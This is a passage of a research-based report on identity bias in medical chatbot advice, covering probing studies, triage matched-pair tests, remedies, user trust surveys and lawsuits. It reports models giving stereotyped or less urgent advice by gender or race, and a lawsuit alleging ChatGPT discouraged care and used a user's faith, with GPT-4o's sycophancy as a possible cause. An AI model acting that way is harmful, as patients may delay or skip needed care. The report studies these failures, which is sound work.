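*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on Llama 2 13B. The probes were highly accurate, and the team described the result as an internal model of the user. But the team used conversations that AI had written to portray particular kinds of people, and identity is easier to detect in these than in ordinary chats. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on real conversations, the best scored only about 70 out of 100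 at telling two groups apart, where guessing would score about 50.

A successful probe may also reveal more about the text than about the model. A user who mentions "my husband" gives a clue that simple word counts could pick up too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the answer, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict it:

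share of the available gain = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Without a floor to compare it with, such as the score from word counts alone, a high probe score doesn't show that a model works out who the user is, beyond carrying forward clues in the text. In an invented example, a probe scores 0.90, word counts score 0.86, and the best possible score is 0.96. The probe then improves on word counts by 0.04 out of a possible 0.10, or 40%. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that some of their claims held up against such a floor, while the text itself largely explained others.

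Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers can change the internal numbers and see whether the answers change.

### When the guess conflicts with what the user said

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested what happens when a user states one identity and then discusses interests that people associate with another. For example, a user might say he is a man and then ask about clothing design. The researchers tested three small open models on 14,000 conversations built from templates. Each conversation had an introduction and six further exchanges.

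The models mostly kept the identity the user had stated, but stereotypes sometimes overrode it. According to the probes, Llama 3.1 8B assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. For white or non-binary users of Gemma 2 9B, the probes indicated the stereotyped group more often than the stated one.

When users asked "What is my gender?" or a similar question, the models rarely named the stereotyped group. But when users asked for advice or a story that depended on their gender, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 8–26% more of its answers, which asking the chatbot directly would not have revealed.

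The probes could exaggerate the problem. In conversations with no clue to the user's age, their readings for two of the models drifted towards "child", so not every reading reflects what the model has inferred about the user. The team therefore also altered the models' internal numbers, pushing them towards the identity the user had stated. The answers then mentioned that identity more often, which shows that these numbers influence what the model writes. However, when the team pushed the numbers towards "no information", the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often instead of becoming neutral.

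None of these conversations was about health. In a medical conversation, the same error could lead a chatbot to overlook a pregnancy because a user who said she was a woman had mostly talked about stereotypically male hobbies.

### Memory and profiles

In the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost never identified a user as Black from an earlier conversation, but it nearly always did from a note in its memory stating the user's race. A saved note therefore works much like a stated identity, even if the user's question doesn't mention that identity.

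According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), OpenAI's rules bar ChatGPT from saving sensitive details such as race, religion or health information unless the user asks it to. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 saved ChatGPT memories and found health disclosures in 41% of them. Most of these disclosures, about a quarter of all the memories, were social or demographic details that can hint at a person's health. The figures don't show how many of these memories users had asked ChatGPT to save.

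User profiles can make a chatbot's advice worse. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about emotions, with and without a user profile in memory. Performance changed significantly for 11 models, and nearly all of those did worse with the profile. The models' emotional advice also showed bias by age and gender. In an earlier experiment, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT put short user biographies before factual questions. MIT News reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 sometimes gave less accurate answers to the users who could benefit most from these models.

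Neither experiment measured how urgently the models would tell someone to seek care. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's results suggest that memory can also improve medical advice when it includes a user's health history.

### Whether leaving identity out prevents the effect

Leaving identity out of a question reduces its effect on the answer but doesn't eliminate it. A name or an earlier conversation can still change the answer, though generally less than an explicit statement does. The remaining average differences between groups seem small, at least for yes-or-no questions.

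A model may assume an identity that the user has not stated. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no clue to race, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed that nearly every user was white, while GPT-5.2 usually chose "unknown". Removing identity from the text may not equalise errors. MIT News reports that the models Gourabathina and colleagues tested made more errors for female patients even without gender cues.

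Users can remove the influence of earlier topics and saved details by starting a new conversation and turning memory off, but the influence of how they write is harder to remove. Someone who normally writes in African American English would have to describe their symptoms in a different dialect, and might describe them less accurately.

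## How unequal advice can harm people, and what reduces it

A chatbot can give two people unequal advice without harming either of them. The person who gets the worse answer may ignore it, or may have an illness that would have cleared up anyway. For a stated identity to cause an injury, four things have to happen:

1. The identity causes an unwarranted change in the answer.
2. A real user receives the worse answer.
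3. The user acts on it.
4. The user's health suffers as a result.

### The evidence for each step

Good evidence supports the first step, at least for some models and identities. In *EQUITRIAGE*, a large recent test of gender, Young and Matthews (2026) turned records of emergency visits to a Boston hospital into 9,346 matched pairs by changing the patient's gender and first name. Five models rated each patient's urgency on a standard five-level scale.

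DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini 3 Flash also rated women as less urgent more often. Two other models showed no clear preference, and the fifth was slightly worse for men.

There is less evidence for the second step. Most experiments used vignettes and forced choices instead of users' own questions. The ChatGPT Health test was closer to real use but had too few borderline cases to be conclusive.

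People act on the advice. Some respondents in Gallup's survey had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of it, though not all of those visits would have been necessary.

No study has followed users to see whether unequal advice worsened their health. Young and Matthews warn that their figures are not estimates of harm, because they did not establish which rating in each pair was right.

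An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a million women describe urgent symptoms to a chatbot, and stating their gender makes the advice wrongly less urgent for 2% of them. Half of those women follow the advice, and the delay causes lasting harm to 5% of those who do:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 500 women harmed

If the true figure for any one step is ten times smaller, the total falls to 50. Researchers have estimated only the first of these rates in experiments, so nobody can yet calculate a realistic total.

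### Lawsuits over medical advice

No known case ties an injury to advice that changed because of a stated identity. The nearest is a lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, filed against OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that doctors found clots in both lungs and said his immobility had probably made them worse.

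According to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice*, ChatGPT told Winters that his symptoms were not dangerous and that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". His lawyers claim in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that the chatbot used his faith against him.

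Even if the allegations are true, they don't establish that Winters's religion changed the medical advice. ChatGPT might have told an atheist to stay at home too, in different words. Winters was using GPT-4o, an older model known for agreeing too readily with users. That tendency alone could explain the advice. To test whether religion had an effect, someone would have to replay his conversations with every reference to his faith removed.

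Other lawsuits concern medical advice but, as reported, do not involve identity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports a mother's claim that ChatGPT gave her son false information about drugs and ignored the growing risk to him. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available. The Israeli news site ynet reported in November 2026 that a 31-year-old engineer had died after allegedly following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine.

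The lack of a known case is weak evidence that such injuries don't happen. A user sees only the answer they received, so a woman whose chest pain a chatbot played down couldn't know that it would have told a man with the same symptoms to go to hospital.

### The kinds of harm

Delayed care is the most obvious danger. If a woman with chest pain is having a heart attack, a lower urgency rating could delay treatment that might have saved heart muscle.

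Too much care can also harm patients. In the Mount Sinai preprint, models recommended more intensive treatment for Black patients than for patients with the same symptoms but no identity label. An unnecessary night in hospital exposes a patient to infections and, in the United States, often leads to a large bill.

A model's output can also stigmatise a patient. Brigham and Women's Hospital reports that, in otherwise identical cases, GPT-4 was more likely to rate Black men than women of any race tested as abusing the opioid Percocet. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues point out that such assumptions can appear in a model's explanation even when its final answer stays the same. The assumptions may then affect how a clinician describes the patient in the medical record.

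A stigmatising remark in a patient's record can affect later decisions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine recent models clinical notes about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. Some versions included wording that doubted, blamed or belittled the patient, such as "is insisting that his pain is still a 10". A single such sentence made the models recommend less treatment, and the wording had a far larger effect than the patient's stated race, gender or age. So a model whose advice barely changes when a patient is described as Black could still undertreat a Black patient if an earlier note called him "narcotic dependent".

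A wrong diagnosis is harder for a doctor to catch when the model states it confidently, as GPT-5.1 did when it attributed a homosexual patient's kidney failure to HIV.

Some patients can also miss part of the advice because the answers they get are harder to read. The 2025 review by Omar and colleagues describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simplified radiology reports to significantly different reading levels depending on the patient's race.

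### Are models worse than biased clinicians?

Critics of medical AI argue that one widely used model can spread the same error to far more people than a biased doctor could. Each week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If stating an identity worsened the advice for one in 10,000 of them, 30,000 people a week would get worse advice. People who asked the same model for a second opinion would probably get the same mistake again, whereas a second doctor might not share the first one's prejudice.

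This has already happened with simpler medical software. Young and Matthews cite an algorithm, used on millions of patients, that treated the cost of past care as a measure of illness and so underestimated how ill Black patients were.

The usual reply to concerns about biased medical chatbots is that human clinicians are biased too, so a biased model might still be an improvement. A company can also correct a model for all its users at once, which is faster than retraining every doctor. Whether a model is an improvement depends on how it compares with clinicians on the same cases.

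An early comparison, *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 19 vignettes that other researchers had used to test clinicians. In a case of possible coronary artery disease, about 40% of physicians thought the disease very likely if the patient was Black and 30% if he was white. One chatbot called it likely for white patients of either sex and for Black men, but unlikely for Black women and Hispanic patients.

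This does not establish that the chatbot was more biased than the physicians. Kim and colleagues saved only the first answer to each version, so some of the differences may be chance, and some may be warranted. For example, both chatbots put the acne drug isotretinoin first for men but not for women, and clinicians also recommended it less often for women. The drug causes severe birth defects, which is a reason to ask about pregnancy before prescribing it.

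Results vary in other comparisons. *All Too Human* (Mitchell, 2024) describes an experiment that gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro a 2016 test originally given to 222 medical students and residents. The trainees and both models rated Black patients' pain lower than white patients' pain. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of a set of false beliefs about racial biology, while the trainees endorsed 12% and GPT-4 endorsed 9%.

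*Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making*, a literature review, describes a study in which ChatGPT's recommendations for depression did not differ significantly between blue-collar and white-collar workers. French physicians, by contrast, tended to offer upper-class patients therapy as well as medication, but lower-class patients only medication.

The benchmark by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues offers the fairest comparison between models and physicians, because both judged the same cases. A gender swap lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than the physicians', although GPT-4o was more accurate before the swap. Clinicians' bias is a good reason to measure models against real care instead of perfect care, but models aren't necessarily fairer than clinicians.

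A doctor who uses a model may also combine its biases with their own. Adam Rodman, who led the pain experiment, told Mitchell that people tend to accept a model's answer when it confirms what they already think and ignore it when it is better than their own.

### Removing identity or asking for fairness

Young and Matthews also tested two simple remedies. One added an instruction to be fair, and the other removed the patient's name, gender and age. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the two patients received different urgency ratings. The ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent, divided by the number in which the man was.

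| Model | Different ratings: no remedy | Fairness instruction | Identity removed | Ratio: no remedy | Fairness instruction | Identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 2.12 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
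| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The fairness instruction made Gemini's ratings more balanced without making them less accurate, but it hardly changed DeepSeek's. With it, GPT-4.1 Nano's and Mistral's ratings differed about three to four times as often. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced all five models' agreement with the hospital's own ratings, and Gemini then put 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

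After name, gender and age were removed, ratings from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron still differed within pairs about as often as before, or more often. The two versions of a pair should then be identical, so the remaining differences are probably random variation rather than a failure of the remedy. Young and Matthews measured random variation separately only for Gemini. If the remaining differences are random, most of the differences without any remedy may have been random too. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 is better evidence of gender bias than its 12% rate, because random variation should affect men and women equally.

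Removing a patient's stated gender is bound to equalise the ratings, apart from chance, because the model no longer receives it. But the removal also discards information, and all five models' ratings agreed less with the hospital's afterwards. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Gemini's agreement fell only from 0.598 to 0.584, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.535 to 0.446 and Nemotron's from 0.436 to 0.208. Some of the loss probably came from removing age, which doctors need. For a patient who is pregnant or fasting, the same answer that others get could be wrong.

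In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025), telling a model to avoid stereotypical demographics also had a limited effect. Without the instruction, the model made the patient Black in more than 85% of the cases it wrote about one condition. The instruction reduced that share by about 18%.

The 2025 review by Omar and colleagues is poor evidence that changing the prompt or adjusting the model would make a current chatbot's medical advice more equal. Omar and colleagues counted seven of their 24 studies as tests of a remedy, four that changed the prompt and three that used algorithms to adjust the model. Six of the seven reported smaller disparities. But the three algorithms were tested on older language models, for tasks such as predicting emotions or analysing legal text. One of the four prompt studies, by Andreadis and colleagues, varied patients' demographics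 to look for bias and did not test a remedy.

### Rewriting the question in neutral terms

Chatbots also respond to how people write, so another remedy is to have software rewrite every question in the same neutral style. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, tested this with 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. An AI model turned each one into a short third-person case description. It removed emotional language and irrelevant details but kept the medical facts, including relevant ones such as age and sex.

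Five models then suggested diagnoses for the original and rewritten questions. For each question, three larger models had voted on which diagnoses were plausible, which were most likely, and which were dangerous enough that a doctor should consider them. The table shows the results before and after rewriting.

| Model | Suggestions that were plausible | Most likely diagnoses included | Dangerous diagnoses included | Answers that admitted uncertainty |
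|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.4% → 86.6% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 32.6% → 26.6% | 63.9% → 14.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.1% → 87.9% | 74.3% → 50.8% | 44.3% → 25.3% | 94.6% → 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% → 84.2% | 67.9% → 54.5% | 34.0% → 28.5% | 59.2% → 14.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 84.1% → 86.5% | 65.5% → 50.1% | 33.3% → 26.2% | 67.7% → 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% → 82.9% | 65.2% → 47.0% | 27.4% → 24.9% | 68.3% → 22.8% |

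Rewriting made the lists of diagnoses shorter and slightly more plausible, but the models missed more of the likely and dangerous conditions. The share of dangerous diagnoses that GPT-5 mini included fell from 44% to 25%. The share of the models' diagnoses that came with an unsupported assumption about the patient rose from 24–48% to 70–77%.

The shorter lists were closer to what doctors write. Physicians on the same service had named about two diagnoses per question and included 17% of the dangerous ones. A doctor may deliberately leave out a dangerous but unlikely diagnosis, but a user who is consulting only a chatbot might need to hear about it.

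The neutral style may not have caused all of the losses. Every rewritten question ended by asking for the single most likely diagnosis, which invites a shorter answer. The reference lists also had gaps, as two clinicians checked 50 of them and agreed that 10 lacked at least one dangerous diagnosis.

Li and colleagues did not compare users of different genders, races or religions, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting makes advice more equal. Rewriting might reduce differences caused by dialect or tone, but it would not remove the effect of a stated identity, because a sentence such as "a 45-year-old woman has chest pain" still gives the patient's gender.

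The rewriting model can also miss the problem it is supposed to fix. When Huang and colleagues had models rewrite stigmatising notes before making a decision, this reduced bias less than giving the models more time to reason, and neither method eliminated it.

### Asking before assuming

Models sometimes invent personal details that they could have asked about. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) took medical questions that gave no demographic details and added one sentence telling the model to pay attention to diversity, equity and inclusion. All 47 models tested sometimes invented a race, an age or a social situation for the patient. Most of these additions were harmless, but some changed the recommended answer.

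Li and colleagues recommend that models ask clarifying questions when a message contains too little information, but they tested only single replies. Most matched-pair experiments also gave models no chance to ask, so there is little direct evidence on whether asking reduces unequal advice.

Researchers could test this by having a model question a simulated patient who gives the same medical answers whatever their stated identity, then comparing the final advice. They would also need to compare the model's questions, which can carry assumptions too. In an emergency, the chatbot should tell the user to call an ambulance before asking anything else.

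### Testing before release

The same fairness instruction helped one model and made others less consistent, so a remedy has to be tested on the model people will use, and again after each major update. Young and Matthews recommend testing every model with matched pairs before a hospital adopts it. Individual doctors can't replace such tests. Emily Alsentzer, a researcher on the GPT-4 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital, notes that clinicians who see one case at a time will struggle to notice a systematic bias.

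The choice of test also affects whether a company detects bias. Among patients to whom DeepSeek gave the same urgency rating, the shares of men and women the hospital had admitted differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A company that checked only this would have concluded that the model was fair, although in the matched pairs DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent than the man twice as often as the reverse.

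Developers have published some tests of their own. Researchers at Google and elsewhere released *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases in large language models* in 2024, and *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) lists it among the benchmarks that vary stated demographics. OpenAI's HealthBench scores replies to synthetic health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. It measures general quality, so a good average score could hide worse advice for one group.

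Omar and colleagues cite a survey of AI tools for clinical decisions that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The survey found that none included an evaluation of fairness across patient groups. Winters' lawsuit asks that OpenAI suspend ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, until independent auditors judge it safe. An audit would detect unequal advice only if it also compared the advice given to users with different identities.

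## How helpful users find the advice, and whether their ratings track its quality

Most people who use chatbots for health say the information helps them. But in experiments, people without medical training have rated accurate and inaccurate answers almost equally highly. User ratings therefore may not reveal bad medical advice, including advice that got worse because someone stated an identity.

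### Four things that surveys often mix

- *Perceived helpfulness* is how useful a reader says an answer is, whatever its medical quality.
- *Trust* is how far the reader believes that the answer, or the chatbot, is reliable.
- *Willingness to follow advice* is how likely the reader says they are to act on it, which may differ from what they do.
- *Medical quality* is how accurate, complete and safe the advice is. Clinicians usually judge it.

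Medical advice can be correct without users finding it helpful. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read conversations between a patient and a medical chatbot. They repeatedly took advice to rest as a failure to treat the patient, and several said that a consultation without a prescription had no value. Someone with a mild viral infection might therefore rate correct advice poorly and prefer a chatbot that suggested antibiotics they didn't need.

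### What users say in surveys

Mendel, Singh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,002 Americans in February 2024 for *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*. Of these, 96% had used search engines for health questions and 32% had used chatbots. The researchers then asked 281 people who used both to compare them.

These respondents found chatbots less useful than search engines but trusted the two about equally. Mendel and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether a source seems competent and whether it seems to serve the user's interests. Search engines may have seemed more competent, but respondents thought their results served advertisers more than chatbots' answers did. Chatbots also caused fewer negative feelings, such as distress.

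Respondents also rated chatbots as less biased. But each person had seen only the answers they received themselves, so they couldn't judge whether chatbots were fairer to women or Muslims.

The comparison with search engines is now dated. Mendel and colleagues thought chatbots might have seemed less useful because many gave no references or inaccurate ones. Many search engines also now show AI-generated summaries, so they are harder to separate from chatbots.

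More recent polls asked American users about several of these things separately. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 1,306 people who use chatbots for health how helpful the information is "in general". KFF asked about satisfaction and trust in early 2026. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* asked users in October 2025 to rate particular qualities of the information.

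| What users said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| The information is extremely or very helpful | 47% | Pew, June 2026 |
| It is somewhat helpful | 48% | Pew, June 2026 |
| They were at least somewhat satisfied with answers about physical health | 92% | KFF, early 2026 |
| They were very satisfied with those answers | 19% | KFF, early 2026 |
| They trust AI a great deal or a fair amount for health information | 69% | KFF, early 2026 |
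| The information is extremely or very convenient to get | 48% | Pew, October 2025 |
| It is extremely or very easy to understand | 41% | Pew, October 2025 |
| It is extremely or very accurate | 18% | Pew, October 2025 |

Users seem to value chatbots more for convenience and clarity than for accuracy. By comparison, 65% of people who get health information from healthcare providers called it highly accurate. The gap between 47% and 18% is only approximate, because Pew's two surveys took place eight months apart and defined chatbot users differently. Even so, many people probably find chatbots' information helpful without thinking it highly accurate.

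In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor. A chatbot can help these people by suggesting questions for the appointment, even if its diagnosis is wrong.

Polls of users leave out people who tried a chatbot and gave up on it, which probably makes the results more favourable. In the October 2025 survey, 45% of frequent users called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. Good experiences may have increased frequent users' trust, or people who distrusted chatbots may have used them less.

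Many users also believe they can spot mistakes. In May 2026, KFF found that 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, compared with 56% of all adults. Two years earlier, when KFF asked a similar question about chatbot information in general, 56% of adults were *not* confident. KFF did not test in either poll whether respondents could tell true information from false.

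### The same advice with a different label

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested how much ratings depend on who people think wrote the advice. Across two experiments, 2,280 people read the same four questions and answers about smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them. But the researchers told one group that a doctor had written them, another that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had worked together.

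People rated the answers as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a doctor alone had written them. The authorship label did not affect how easy they found the answers to understand. In the second experiment, they were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved, even when they were told a doctor had revised it.

These effects were small. In the first experiment, the "doctor" group's reliability ratings were on average 0.28 standard deviations higher than the "AI" group's. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "doctor" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

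The label had no clear effect on whether people saved a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. Participants were offered this fictitious link at the end of the second experiment, and 19.3% of the "doctor" group, 18.5% of the "AI" group and 22.9% of the joint group saved it. Chance could explain these differences. Saving a link is a much smaller step than taking a medicine, so the label could still affect whether people follow the advice.

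*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) found a similar effect in an experiment with 1,502 American adults. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the credibility of advice at 3.53 when it supposedly came from a human nurse, 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT and 3.13 when it came from a specialised "AI nurse". Describing the AI as a health specialist did not make its advice seem more credible.

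Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched what most people would expect. In a scenario about a patient with chest discomfort, some participants read advice to seek emergency care, while others read advice to treat acid reflux because other details made a heart attack unlikely. The reflux advice was accurate for the patient described, but participants rated it 0.48 points less credible. In a scenario about diet and cholesterol, the drop in credibility for surprising but accurate advice was only 0.20 points.

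People thus seem to judge advice partly by whether it fits what they already believe. This could protect users if a chatbot wrongly told them to stay at home with chest pain, since most people know that chest pain can be an emergency. It would protect them less if the chatbot made the same mistake about diabetic ketoacidosis, which fewer people would recognise.

Merely mentioning AI can also lower people's opinion of a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician. Their average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 when the physician was described as using AI only for administration, which would not normally affect a diagnosis.

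### Whether readers notice inaccurate answers

The label experiments kept the advice the same, so they can't show whether people notice when it gets worse. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions from patients on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as accurate and the rest as inaccurate.

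A different group of about 100 people took part in each of three experiments. Each person read ten questions, each with a doctor's answer, an accurate AI answer or an inaccurate AI answer. The first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right 50–53% of the time, about the same as chance.

The second group rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Validity was a yes-or-no question, and all other ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5.

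| Rating | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Inaccurate AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Readers rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones. But they still called 87% of the inaccurate answers valid, and they were about as willing to follow them as the doctors' answers.

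In one of the questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that it might. The doctor said no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube. Someone who doesn't know the condition would find it hard to judge between the replies because both sound reasonable.

The third group saw the answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label increased people's trust in accurate AI answers but had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate ones.

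The study may overstate how badly readers did, because some answers it labeled "inaccurate" were not clearly wrong. An answer got that label even if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers from AI and from doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers may therefore have been labeled inaccurate partly because the first physicians distrusted AI.

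GPT-3 is also far behind current chatbots. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small experiment with newer models, found a similar pattern. Five physicians gave the models clearly different ratings, whereas ten laypeople rated them all favourably and about equally. For ChatGPT, answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. For Gemini, laypeople tended to place more trust in answers that physicians rated more accurate. With so few raters, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

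### When people consult the chatbot themselves

In ordinary use, people write their own questions and can ask follow-up questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 adults in the UK do this with ten invented medical scenarios. The two headache messages described earlier, which received opposite advice, came from this experiment.

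Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

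When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users but was significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

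The conversations show that relevant conditions went missing at two points.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred because users often didn't give the models enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. One user with symptoms of gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

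Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards a single explanation. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case, and another recommended the Australian emergency number to a participant in the UK.

The second loss came when users left a relevant condition the model had mentioned out of their final answer, which happened in at least 31% of conversations with each model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were correct. They chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

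The fall from 94.9% for the models to under 34.5% for users may exaggerate the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a user who named one or two. When models and users could choose only one level of care, the gap was about 12 percentage points.

The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone who is really in pain can describe it from experience and has more reason to read carefully, but may be too frightened to do so. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* that chatbots lack a skill doctors practise daily, that of drawing out a diagnosis from incomplete and disorganised information.

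The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models know more medicine and may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues warn that better test scores may not help real users. In their experiment, a model's scores on exam questions largely failed to predict how well people did when using it. Conversations with simulated patients, which researchers often use in place of real people, were hardly better predictors.

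This also limits what matched pairs can show about harm, because two people who receive the same reply may still reach different decisions.

### What a high helpfulness rating shows

A high rating is good evidence that a user understood the answer and found it convenient, and it can also show that they are likely to use the chatbot again or recommend it. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were significantly more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. However, they did not choose the right level of care more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming medical conditions.

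A high rating is much weaker evidence that the advice was medically sound. Shekar and colleagues' figures show how weak. Out of 1,000 answers like theirs, 560 would be accurate and 440 inaccurate. If readers called 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones valid, the results would be:

| Reader's verdict | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
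| Valid | 532 | 383 | 58% |
| Not valid | 28 | 57 | 33% |

Overall, 56% of answers are accurate, compared with 58% of those users rate favourably and 33% of those they rate unfavourably. An unfavourable rating is therefore more informative than a favourable one, but most inaccurate answers don't receive one. Of every 1,000 answers, 440 would be inaccurate, and users would rate only 57 of those unfavourably. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but its users might be no better at noticing them.

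These ratings may not become more accurate with experience, because users often never learn whether the advice was right. Someone who follows advice to take unnecessary antibiotics for a cold will usually recover anyway, and may then rate the advice as helpful.

Measuring medical quality therefore requires clinicians, who also have to judge validity and harm separately. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), nine physicians judged 212 chatbot answers to health questions from 34 people at an American university. They rated 76% of the answers as valid but only 67% as not harmful, so they must have seen some valid answers as potentially harmful. The questions came from a contest that offered $1,000 for the most harmful answers, which probably made harmful answers more common than in ordinary use. Only one physician judged each answer, and the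 models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are now outdated.

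## Whether users can tell that their identity changed the answer

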